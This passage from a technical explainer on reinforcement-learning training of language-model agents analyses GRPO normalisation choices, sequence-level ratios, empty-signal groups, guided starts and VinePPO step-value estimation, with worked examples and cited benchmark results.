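Four of the eight repair attempts passed, which gave advantages of +1 and −1. With fewer passes the standard deviation is smaller, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages more:

| Passes out of 8 | Standard deviation | Pass | Fail | Pass, undivided | Fail, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
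| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |

Within a group, the division multiplies every advantage by the same number, so the update still favours the same attempts. What changes is the weight of one task against another. In a large group for a task with success rate p, the mean approaches p and the standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)). The average update is then

E[(R − p) ∇ log π(τ)] / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

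because the numerator is the policy gradient of the success rate. The same factor appears when we differentiate 2 arcsin √p:

d/dp (2 arcsin √p) = 2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

Training therefore climbs the average of 2 arcsin √p over tasks, where plain policy gradient climbs the average of p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived this result and similar ones for other recipes:

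| Recipe | What it climbs, approximately | Weight on a small gain in p |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | p | 1 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1/(p(1 − p)) |
| Average the gradients of correct answers only | log p | 1/p |

All four functions rise with p, so a policy that solved every task would be best under any of them. They differ when improving performance on one task makes another worse. Under the arcsine, going from 5% to 10% on a hard task counts almost as much as going from 50% to 60% on a medium one. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself and expect the best choice to depend on the context.

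Liu and colleagues call this weighting a difficulty bias, since it is largest for tasks that the policy almost always or almost never solves. It is easy to overstate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes nearly decided groups as dominating the update while contested ones barely count. An identity proved by Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, contradicts this. With k passes among G attempts, and leaving aside clipping and length, the update from one group is

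σ · (average gradient of the passes − average gradient of the failures), where σ = √(k(G − k))/G

Without dividing by σ, a group's weight is σ² instead of σ. For groups of eight with the same contrast between passes and failures, dividing gives an even split a weight of 0.5 and a single pass 0.33, compared with 0.25 and 0.11 without it. Evenly split groups move the policy most in both cases, but dividing reduces the ratio between the two weights from 2.3 to 1.5.

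When advantages are divided by the standard deviation, groups where nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail do add more noise relative to their signal than evenly split groups. The squared advantages add up to the group size G in any group with both outcomes, so if the attempts' gradients are of similar size, a group with one pass adds as much noise as an evenly split one, but less signal.

Small groups weaken the reweighting further. The large-group formula gives a task with a 5% success rate 2.3 times the weight of a task at 50%. Bay and Yearick's exact sum for groups of eight gives it only 1.3 times the weight, because two-thirds of the groups for the harder task contain no pass and contribute no gradient. The harder task needs a group of 69 attempts to come within 5% of its large-group gradient, while the 50% task needs 11.

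Bay and Yearick examined this effect using Big-Math, which lists how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each of about 216,000 mathematics problems. In the large-group limit, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time contribute 13.9% of the gradient without division by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

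The hardest quarter of the simulated tasks reached a 99% success rate with the advantage divided by σ and 88% without the division. This is weak evidence for keeping the division, because each task had its own one-parameter policy, so progress on one task could not affect the others. The division also at least doubles every update, since σ is never above 0.5, so some of the gap may come from larger steps.

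### Averaging over tokens

The original GRPO objective also divides each attempt's contribution by its length in tokens. If two failed attempts of 500 and 5,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.002 in the short attempt and −0.0002 in the long one. Liu and colleagues point out that this penalises long wrong answers less than short ones, and favours shorter answers among correct ones.

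We can write down what the division maximises. With a fixed baseline b, the update follows the gradient of

E[ (R − b) / |τ| ]

A failed response receives a penalty of b/|τ|, the baseline divided by the response's length, so the policy can reduce the penalty by writing more. Subtracting a baseline normally leaves the average gradient unchanged, but here the baseline is divided by a length that depends on the policy's own choices, so it affects the average gradient.

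In the repair example, the average advantage after diagnosis B is −0.6. Suppose the agent can then write a short report, which brings the total to 1,000 tokens, or a long one, which brings it to 4,000. The average multiplier on this choice is −0.0006 for the short report and −0.00015 for the long one, so training favours the long report even though it has no effect on the tests. After diagnosis A, the multipliers are +0.0006 and +0.00015, so training favours the short report. The agent therefore learns to write longer reports when its work has gone badly than when it has gone well.

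Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), which doesn't divide by the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of each attempt's length. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on MATH problems with each method. Under GRPO, the model's answers kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter on five mathematics benchmarks, without reducing accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining also gave longer answers as GRPO training went on.

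These results suggest that dividing by length caused part of the growth in answers, which developers had often read as a sign that the model was learning to reason at length. The comparison removed both divisions together, so it does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. But dividing by the standard deviation scales all attempts at a task equally, so it does not directly favour long failures over short ones.

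The same divisor predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in the PPO code of five open-source projects, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where dividing by length is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Removing either division changes the size of the updates. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), dropping the standard deviation shrinks the loss by up to about a factor of 3 in groups of eight, while dropping the length divisor without a replacement enlarges it by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 30,000. A developer who switches methods should therefore replace the length divisor with a constant and retune the learning rate.

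Another common option is to average the terms over all tokens in a group or batch. Every token then has the same weight, as in Dr. GRPO, but long attempts have more weight in total. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object in *Balanced Aggregation* that the relative weight of passes and failures then depends on their lengths. Suppose four passes have 1,000 tokens each and an advantage of +1, and four failures have 3,000 tokens each and an advantage of −1. The failures then supply 12,000 of the 16,000 tokens, and the average advantage per token is −0.5.

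This does not change the objective in the way that dividing by each attempt's own length does, although Huang and colleagues call it a bias. If the total number of tokens is nearly constant from batch to batch, the previous section's argument still applies, so on average each action gets the update its true advantage would give, whatever the advantages add up to. Huang and colleagues also report that the training loss drifted far above zero under token averaging. That is not in itself a sign of harm, since an average advantage of −0.5 gives a loss of +0.5 when all ratios are 1.

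The imbalance does add noise. The constant baseline that minimises noise is

b* = E[R · |∇ log π(τ)|²] / E[|∇ log π(τ)|²]

which weights each score by the squared size of the attempt's gradient. Longer attempts tend to have larger gradients, so if failures are longer, the best baseline is below the plain success rate. Huang and colleagues' own method averages over tokens separately for passes and failures, then weights the two averages by the number of attempts in each. With scores of 1 and 0, this amounts to subtracting a mean that counts each attempt once per token. In the example that mean is 4,000/16,000 = 0.25, so passes get +0.75 and failures −0.25, up to a common scale.

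They tested the three ways of averaging on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. These are the accuracies at the end of training, in per cent, averaged over six benchmarks:

| Model and training set | Mean per attempt | Mean over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
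| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

Averaging over all tokens did worse than averaging per attempt in three of the four settings. But at the best point during training it did better in three of the four, so the ranking depends on when training stops. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that token averaging suits a model whose answers vary widely in length, while averaging per attempt suits one whose failures are much longer than its passes. The 7-billion-parameter model was closer to the first description and the smaller model to the second, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

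### One ratio per token or one per response

When a batch serves for several updates, GRPO corrects for the policy's movement with a separate probability ratio for each token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replaced these with a single ratio for the whole response. Their method, GSPO, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

sᵢ = (π_θ(τᵢ) / π_old(τᵢ))^(1/|τᵢ|)

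Every token in the response has the same weight sᵢ, and clipping drops the whole response or none of it. Zheng and colleagues argue that a probability ratio corrects for the old policy only when averaged over many samples, whereas GRPO has one sample at each token position. They believe the resulting noise builds up over long responses and can make training collapse. They think the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does.

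This reasoning does not fully justify the formula. A ratio computed from one sample is noisy, but the noise can average out over a batch. Also, the exact correction for a whole response is the ratio without the root that GSPO takes. If one token in a 1,000-token response has become 50% more likely and the others have not changed, the exact ratio is 1.5, while GSPO's is 1.0004.

Zheng and colleagues clipped GSPO's ratio at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, so this response would fall just over the upper limit and stop contributing. They set GRPO's upper limit at 0.27 above 1, where only the one token would stop contributing and the other 999 would remain. Because GSPO's limits are so narrow, its ratio hardly changes the weight of the responses it keeps, and mainly excludes those on which the policy has moved too far.

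An experiment in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this reading. The paper trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twice with GSPO's clipping, using the sequence ratio as a weight in only one run, and the reward curves mostly overlapped.

The clipping does seem to help. Zheng and colleagues started from the base version of the same model and made four updates per batch. With the same amount of computation, GSPO reached higher training reward and better results on mathematics and programming benchmarks than GRPO, while clipping about a hundred times as many tokens.

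The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. After one update, roughly 10% of the subnetworks chosen for the same response had changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO converged properly only when the researchers stored the original choices and reused them, whereas GSPO did not need this. They later used GSPO for the Qwen3 models. The case for GSPO is therefore strongest when a mixture of experts is trained with several updates per batch.

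GSPO is also used to train agents. *Glasseek* (2026) bases its training of search agents on it, and *ACLArena* (2026) uses it for every stage of agent training, arguing that token ratios are too noisy over long trajectories. *HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for treating an entire chain of reasoning as one unit. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a shared ratio obscures token-level credit and often requires tight clipping, which can slow learning.

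The objection about credit is weak while all tokens share one advantage, because there are no differences in credit to obscure. For methods that assign different advantages to different steps, Zheng and colleagues provide GSPO-token, which keeps the shared ratio but accepts a separate advantage for each token. A stronger objection is that GSPO keeps both of the biases that Liu and colleagues identified, because it still divides by the standard deviation and by each response's length.

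### Tool output and turns

The policy gradient excludes text returned by tools, so the training code multiplies the loss by 1 for tokens the policy wrote and by 0 for the rest. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to operate websites, masks tool output this way. Without the mask, a successful repair would also train the model to reproduce the test logs it had read, and a failed repair would train it to assign those logs lower probability.

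The mask should apply to token counts too. If the policy wrote 2,000 tokens and tools returned 8,000, dividing by all 10,000 would shrink the weight of the policy's tokens to a fifth.

Agent training code also differs in how it computes the group mean. Some programs store each turn as a separate training example, with a copy of the trajectory's final score, and take the mean and standard deviation over these copies. An attempt with eight turns then counts eight times. Suppose a group consists of one success in two turns and one failure in eight:

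- Counting each trajectory once gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The advantages are +1 and −1.
- Counting once per turn gives a mean of 2/10 = 0.2 and a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The advantages are +2 and −0.5.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) gives the general rule for scores of 1 and 0. If failures average Δ times as many turns as successes, per-turn counting multiplies a success's advantage by √Δ and divides a failure's by √Δ. Here Δ is 4, so the factor is 2.

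How much each turn ends up counting depends on the averaging of the loss as well. If every turn has the same number of tokens, the possible combinations give:

| Group mean counts | Loss averages over | Weight per turn, success | Weight per turn, failure | Total, success | Total, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | Each trajectory, then the group | +0.25 | −0.0625 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
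| Trajectories | All tokens | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Turns | All tokens | +0.2 | −0.05 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Averaging within each trajectory and counting per turn both make a turn of the short success weigh four times as much as a turn of the long failure. Averaging does this by dividing by each trajectory's own length, and the resulting preference for long failures remains however large the group is. Per-turn counting does it by changing the baseline, which one trajectory hardly affects in a large group. The lower baseline may even reduce noise for the same reason that Huang and colleagues' method does, which is that trajectories with more turns tend to have larger gradients.

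Per-turn counting introduces some length bias in small groups. If four of eight attempts pass and each attempt takes four turns, the mean is 0.5 and each failure has an advantage of −1. If one of the failures instead runs to 20 turns, the mean falls to 0.33 and the advantage of every failure becomes −0.71, so the long attempt receives a smaller penalty per token than it would have if it had stopped at four turns.

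Published code follows both conventions. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* reports that the code released with ToRL, SimpleTIR, Search-R1 and AgentGym-RL counts trajectories, while Agent Lightning and the GRPO baseline released with GiGPO count turns. The same attempts may therefore have received different advantages in two papers that both report "multi-turn GRPO". All six implementations average the loss over tokens.

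*OpenWebRL* also avoids dividing by the number of turns, because doing so would weaken the signal from hard tasks that need many steps. The drawback is that long failures have more total weight, which *When Credit Turns Against Tools* links to agents losing their ability to use tools.

### What supports the defaults

The table separates choices that change what the training maximises from those that, in large groups, only change its noise.

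| Choice | Effect | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the standard deviation | Changes the objective by reweighting tasks | Mostly inherited from the original GRPO; Bay and Yearick's simulation favours it for hard tasks, while Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer it |
| Divide by each attempt's own length | Changes the objective by favouring long failures and short successes | The derivation and Liu and colleagues' experiments count against it, but it finished ahead of token averaging in three of four settings |
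| Divide by a constant or by all tokens in a large batch | Keeps the objective, apart from small variations in the batch total | The derivation; mixed benchmark results for token averaging |
| Use one ratio per response | No effect on the first update; later changes which attempts still count | Strong results on a mixture-of-experts model, probably due to the clipping |
| Mask tool output | Keeps the objective correct | The policy gradient itself |
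| Count once per turn in the mean | Mainly changes noise; also reweights tasks if the code divides by the standard deviation | A plausible noise argument, but some length bias in small groups |

The default normalisation in verl, a widely used training framework, has already changed once. In March 2025 Liu and colleagues listed verl among the projects whose PPO code divided the loss by response length. By 2026 Huang and colleagues described its default as averaging over all tokens.

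If the goal is the highest average success rate, the derivations support subtracting the group mean, dividing by a constant and masking tool output. Dividing by the standard deviation makes sense if gains on very hard or very easy tasks matter more. A sequence-level ratio is worth trying when the model is a mixture of experts or each batch is used for several updates. Logging the lengths of passes and failures separately helps with any of these settings. If failures grow longer while accuracy stays flat, the length divisor is the first setting to check.

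## Keeping groups from giving no signal

These settings have no effect when every attempt in a group gets the same score. If all eight repair attempts fail, or all eight pass, each score equals the group's mean, so every token has an advantage of zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so dividing by it would give 0/0, and training code sets the advantage to zero instead. A KL penalty may still change the policy, but the scores don't contribute to the update.

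The attempts may still differ in quality. If four of the eight failures contain diagnosis A and the other four contain diagnosis B, GRPO cannot distinguish them because all eight have the same score.

### How often it happens

If the policy solves a task with probability p, then G independent attempts all pass with probability pᴳ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. The chance that a group gives no signal is the sum:

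P(no signal) = pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task with a 95% success rate produces as many groups with no signal as one with a 5% success rate. The repair task starts at 50%, where fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight are unanimous. Once the policy always picks diagnosis A, the success rate is 80% and 17% of groups are unanimous.

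Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the Big-Math success rates and found that 44% of groups would give no signal at a group size of eight, and 17% at a group size of 64. They assumed that the 11.2% of problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in none or all of its 64 logged attempts would give no signal at any group size. That assumption is too strong, because a policy that solves a problem 1% of the time would fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

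These shares overstate how much learning is lost. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that without division by the standard deviation, the squared advantages in a group sum to (G − 1)p(1 − p) on average, or (1 − 1/G)p(1 − p) per attempt. Going from groups of eight to groups of 64 raises the amount per attempt by only 12.5%, even though the share of silent groups at a 5% success rate falls from 66% to 4%, because the same rare passes fall into fewer, larger groups. Silent groups also don't bias the update without this division, since a rare pass in a mixed group gets a large advantage that compensates for them. But they waste generated attempts and leave fewer tasks contributing to each update, which makes it noisier.

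### Watching for it in a run

A developer should log the shares of all-fail and all-pass groups separately, and count them before any filter removes them. A rising all-pass share usually means the policy has mastered some tasks. A high all-fail share may mean the tasks are too hard, but a broken verifier or environment produces the same pattern.

Some training code logs the combined share of all-correct and all-wrong groups as `frac_reward_zero_std`. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), this share stayed below 0.35 in stable runs, but 0.35 is not a general threshold. With the same 1.7-billion-parameter model and groups of eight, the share in Ellison and colleagues' baseline runs averaged 0.54 on mathematics and 0.63 on logic puzzles.

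The combined figure can also miss the problem. If the reward includes a small bonus for short answers, eight wrong answers of different lengths get slightly different scores, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation produces advantages as large as those from differences in correctness. Counting groups by the verifier's correctness score alone is safer.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO across checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems and relative performance. A weaker policy fails more often anyway, so this result supports using all-fail groups as a warning sign but doesn't show that they cause the lower performance.

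The common remedies change different things:

| Remedy | Effect on the training tasks | Effect on credit within a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Resample until groups are mixed | None on their average weight, if the replacements are fresh random tasks | None |
| Use larger groups | Fewer distinct tasks for the same budget | None, apart from less noise per task |
| Choose tasks of middling difficulty | Less weight on very hard and very easy tasks | None |
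| Start part-way along a known solution | Same tasks, but from states the policy might not reach by itself | Fewer turns share the score |
| Grade the final result | Same tasks, but a different goal | None |

### Resampling until the batch is full

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularized resampling under the name dynamic sampling. The training code generates groups, discards those in which all attempts pass or all fail, and draws more tasks until the batch is full of mixed groups. DAPO also averages the loss over tokens, raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster, and treats over-long answers more gently.

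The researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and added the changes one at a time. Plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024. The other changes raised the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50%. This was the largest single gain, but it only shows what dynamic sampling adds on top of the other changes. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so eight points is between two and three problems.

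Resampling does not change the direction of the average update. A discarded group would have contributed nothing, so the kept groups add up to the same total as all the groups drawn. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) proves this and concludes that dynamic sampling takes a larger step towards the same objective. DAPO's optimiser, AdamW, rescales each gradient by its recent size, so the benefit probably comes more from lower noise than from the larger step.

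The proof holds only if each replacement is a fresh random task. Ellison and colleagues tested a version that instead retries the same task up to four more times. With retries, a task with a 5% success rate yields a mixed group 87% of the time instead of 34%, while a task with a 50% success rate gains almost nothing. Retrying therefore shifts weight towards tasks with very low or very high success rates.

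If a share u of groups is unanimous, filling one place in the batch takes 1/(1 − u) groups on average. That is 1.8 groups at 44% and 3 at 66%. *DAPO* reports little effect on overall training time, because the longest answers dominate generation time when the system waits for all of them, and because training needed fewer steps. Others have found the cost harder to absorb:

- *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, removed a 15.75% share of silent groups by generating 1.87 times as many trajectories. Each epoch took about 40% longer. Results improved slightly, but the researchers went back to GRPO because of the cost. The formula predicts only 1.19 times as many trajectories, so their code must have generated surplus groups or discarded some that still had a little variance.
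- *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to write database queries, generates 16 attempts for each of 12 candidate tasks per place in the batch. It scores them before the costly training computation and leaves a place empty if too few groups are mixed.

*What Broke & Why* says that dynamic sampling makes groups that give no signal "a solved problem", but requires extra generation. When generation is the bottleneck, this drawback can outweigh the benefit. If the policy cannot yet do a task, sampling again mostly produces more failures. In *Where to Start, How to Move*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared DAPO with GRPO on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where agents carry out requests by calling tools. With the same number of generated trajectories, DAPO finished 12 points behind GRPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and 7 points ahead for an 8-billion-parameter model.

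### More attempts or more tasks

A developer can instead make groups larger. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes an extreme case, BroRL, which increases the attempts per task from 16 to 512 and so rejects fewer groups. On a fixed budget, however, larger groups mean training on fewer tasks.

With a fixed number of attempts per update, making more attempts at each task leaves room for fewer tasks. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared one attempt at each of many tasks with eight attempts at each of an eighth as many, using equally good baselines for both, and found that the gradient was noisier with fewer tasks. In practice, however, GRPO also needs the group to compute the baseline. With 256 attempts per update, *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) found that 32 tasks with eight attempts each beat 256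 tasks with one attempt each on all six combinations of model and dataset, by between 1 and 16 points of test accuracy.

The evidence for increasing group size beyond a modest number is mixed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 attempts per task with 64 on school word problems and found similar final performance. The model learned more from each training problem with 64 attempts, but training with 5 needed much less computation. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that, for a fixed batch size, the best split shifts towards more attempts per task and fewer tasks as total compute grows. *When Do Larger Batches Help* attributes this shift partly to fewer groups that give no signal and partly to less interference between tasks. No single group size suits every run, which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' rule that the best size depends on the model and the data.

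*QuasiMoTTo* (2026) gets more mixed groups without more attempts by sampling each group's attempts jointly, so that they cover more of the policy's possible answers than independent samples would. At the same group size, it produced fewer groups with no signal throughout training.

### Choosing tasks by difficulty

Tasks with a success rate near 50% rarely produce groups that give no signal, so a developer can select those tasks. The simplest way is to measure each task's success rate before training and drop the tasks with rates near 0% or 100%. But the rates change as the policy learns, so this selection goes out of date.

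Ellison and colleagues try to predict how training will change each task's success rate. They train a copy of the policy briefly on 512 tasks, then make four attempts at every task with the original policy and four with the copy. Their method, Aperture, favours tasks that the brief training moved away from certain failure but not close to certain success. If a task's success rate rises from 5% to 20%, the share of its groups of eight that give no signal falls from 66% to 17%. A task that rises from 55% to 92% gains more accuracy, but half its groups then give no signal.

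On mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs, they report:

| Method | Accuracy | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 37.7% | 45.8% |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.5% | 47.1% |
| Aperture | 39.5% | 60.7% |
| Aperture without any uniform sampling | 38.9% | 63.1% |
| Aperture with dynamic sampling | 40.1% | 62.8% |

The preparation uses 14.7% as many attempts as the main run. Aperture normally draws a quarter of its tasks uniformly. Removing this uniform sampling produced more mixed groups but lowered accuracy, so a high share of mixed groups is a poor target in itself. Aperture did not help on a set of tasks that the model already solved at least 80% of the time.

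*Prompts Live on an Arc* also shows that selecting tasks changes the objective, because progress on a task counts in proportion to how often training draws it. If the goal is to solve the hardest tasks, a fixed filter may remove them. Introducing them later avoids this. In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on medium and then hard mathematics problems and found that learning became more stable. They also switched to a different starting model, so the ordering may not account for all of the improvement.

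An intermediate success rate also doesn't guarantee that the agent has anything left to learn from a task. A repair agent that always picks diagnosis A still fails 20% of the time because the tests are unreliable. A difficulty filter would keep this task in training, even though none of the agent's remaining choices affects the score.

### Starting part-way along a solution

An agent that fails early in a long task never practises the later steps. Kim and colleagues address this by starting the agent partway through a successful reference trajectory. The training code resets the environment and replays the recorded actions up to a handoff point, so that files and accounts are in the correct state. The policy receives the history and continues to the end. All 16 attempts in a group start from the same handoff point, the score covers the whole episode, and the loss includes only tokens the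 policy wrote. In evaluation, the agent always starts from the beginning.

The researchers varied where the handoff happens and how it moves. Under a threshold rule, it moves earlier after 12 or more successes out of 16 and later after none or one. Under a bandit rule, the code records successes for each task and position, draws a plausible success rate p from that record, and favours positions where 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶, the chance of a mixed group, is high. Handoffs fall either between user requests or, more finely, between single tool calls. These are the success rates on BFCL, in per cent:

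| Training method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO from the beginning | 22.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| DAPO from the beginning | 19.7 | 42.0 | 58.7 |
| Threshold between requests, initially at the beginning | 22.0 | 53.7 | 55.0 |
| Threshold between requests, initially near the end | 24.3 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| Threshold between tool calls | 23.3 | 54.3 | 56.0 |
| Random position between tool calls | 29.0 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
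| Bandit between tool calls | 30.0 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

At every model size, starting near the end worked better than starting at the beginning, and choosing the starting point with the bandit worked best. Random starting points did nearly as well as the bandit for the smallest model, so variety in the starting point may explain much of the gain there. On three kinds of BFCL task absent from training, the bandit averaged 2 to 4 points more than GRPO. The evaluation repeats each task three times but does not measure variation between training runs, so the one-point differences are weak evidence.

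On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps by writing Python, the threshold rule raised success from 43.1% to 47.2% on the normal test set and from 20.9% to 22.3% on the harder one. Training took about 21% less GPU time because the policy generated shorter continuations. But the method requires a successful trajectory for each task and an environment that can replay it.

Guided starts shorten the part of a trajectory that shares one score, but they don't divide the credit within it. Kim and colleagues point out that a failure may come from a mistake long after the handoff. Where the handoff happens also determines what the agent can learn. If the repair agent starts just after reading the code, the reading no longer adds noise and the diagnosis still gets a signal. If it starts after diagnosis A, the agent no longer makes the one decision that matters, and although 83% of groups of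 eight are mixed, they are mixed only through luck.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization*, use reference solutions differently. When every attempt at a problem fails, they replace one with a verified solution from a teacher model, and they phase this out during training. In a group of eight, the seven remaining failures then each have an advantage of −0.38. Because these advantages are equal, the failures' updates cancel on average, so the teacher's solution determines the direction of the update and the policy in effect imitates it. The phasing out seems to matter. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one existing method that keeps using teacher solutions averaged 33.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, below plain GRPO's 35.4%. Adding their changes to that method raised its average to 38.2%.

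### Grading the final result

A reward of 1 or 0 gives a repair that passes nine out of ten tests the same score as one that passes none. If the reward is instead the share of tests passed, eight failed repairs can have eight different scores, so the group can give a signal even when no repair passes every test.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that the pass-rate reward sped up early learning but did not improve final performance overall. Compared with the binary reward, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with one try per problem and worse with many. Qwen3-4B did 1 to 3 points worse regardless of the number of tries. One likely reason is that the pass-rate reward changes the goal. A policy that reliably passes 80% of each problem's tests gets a higher average reward than one that fully solves 70% of the problems and passes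 no tests on the others.

Graded rewards also make dividing by the standard deviation riskier. If seven attempts score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, the slightly better attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as one success alongside seven failures.

A graded score distinguishes between failed attempts, but every turn in an attempt still gets the same advantage, so the score does not show which step caused the failure. It can also rank attempts misleadingly. Suppose eight of ten tests already pass before the agent changes anything. An agent that misdiagnoses the bug and makes a harmless edit scores 0.8, while one that finds the bug but leaves a syntax error in the patch scores 0. Training then discourages the correct diagnosis.

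## Estimating the worth of a step by sampling

Crediting the agent's diagnosis separately from its report requires estimates of the value just before and just after the diagnosis. A developer can get these estimates by training a second model to predict them or by sampling. With sampling, the training code can either restart the policy from an intermediate state and count how often it succeeds, or compare attempts that happened to pass through the same state.

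### Restarting the policy from the middle

VinePPO, the method that Kazemnejad and colleagues propose, applies the definition of value directly. For each state s in an attempt, the training code gives the policy the text up to that point and lets it finish K times. The average score of these continuations η₁, …, η_K estimates the value, and the change in value across a step estimates the step's advantage:

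V̂(s) = (1/K) Σₖ R(ηₖ)

Â(sₜ, aₜ) = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

At the last step, the attempt's actual score replaces V̂(sₜ₊₁). The continuations are used only to estimate values, and the policy trains on the original attempts. The gradient is correct on average even when K = 1, so more continuations only reduce the noise.

Take the fourth repair attempt, which found diagnosis A but failed the tests. GRPO gave its diagnosis an advantage of −1. Nine continuations from before the diagnosis succeed half the time on average, and nine from after it succeed 80% of the time, so the estimated gain averages 0.3. Its standard error is

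√(0.5 × 0.5/9 + 0.8 × 0.2/9) = 0.21

About one such measurement in 20 comes out negative, and about one in 13 comes out at exactly zero. The table compares this error with that of the plain group baseline, without division by the standard deviation:

| Estimate | Typical error, diagnosis A (true advantage +0.3) | Typical error, patch after A (true advantage 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Final score − 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
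| 1 continuation per state | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 3 continuations per state | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 9 continuations per state | 0.21 | 0.19 |

With one continuation per state, the estimates in this example are noisier than the group baseline. With nine continuations, the error is about half as large at the diagnosis and even smaller at the patch. Neighbouring steps share an estimate, so if the continuations after the diagnosis happen to succeed unusually often, the diagnosis gets too much credit and the patch gets too little by the same amount.

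The attempt's own score is used only at the last step, the report, so the report's credit depends on the luck of the unreliable tests (+0.2 or −0.8 after diagnosis A). Sampling more continuations does not remove this noise.

The amount of text to generate grows quickly with the number of steps. If an attempt has T steps of equal length, sampling K continuations after each step generates K(T − 1)/2 times as much text as the attempt itself. With K = 9, that is 13.5 times as much for the four-turn repair and about 220 times for a 50-turn job.

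### VinePPO against PPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on mathematics with two base models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They fine-tuned each model on worked solutions, then trained it separately on GSM8K and on MATH. Every method, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, trained on 64 attempts per question. VinePPO kept PPO's settings and changed only how the advantages were estimated, using nine continuations per state. It had the highest test accuracy in all four combinations of model and dataset, with a wider margin on the harder MATH problems. It also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy.

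The budget of 64 attempts doesn't count the continuations, so the fairer comparison is the time each method needs to reach PPO's best accuracy. On MATH, the researchers measured:

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per training step, PPO | 80 | 312 |
| Seconds per training step, VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
| Training steps VinePPO needed, relative to PPO | 1/9 | 1/2.8 |
| Time VinePPO needed, relative to PPO | 1/3.0 | 1/1.51 |

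The average step times suggest a smaller time saving for the 1.1-billion-parameter model, closer to a factor of 1.9. VinePPO also saves memory, since PPO's value model and its optimiser take up 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

Raising K from 1 to 3 to 9 improved the smaller model's accuracy on both datasets. On MATH it also shortened training, because each update's greater effectiveness more than made up for the extra time it took.

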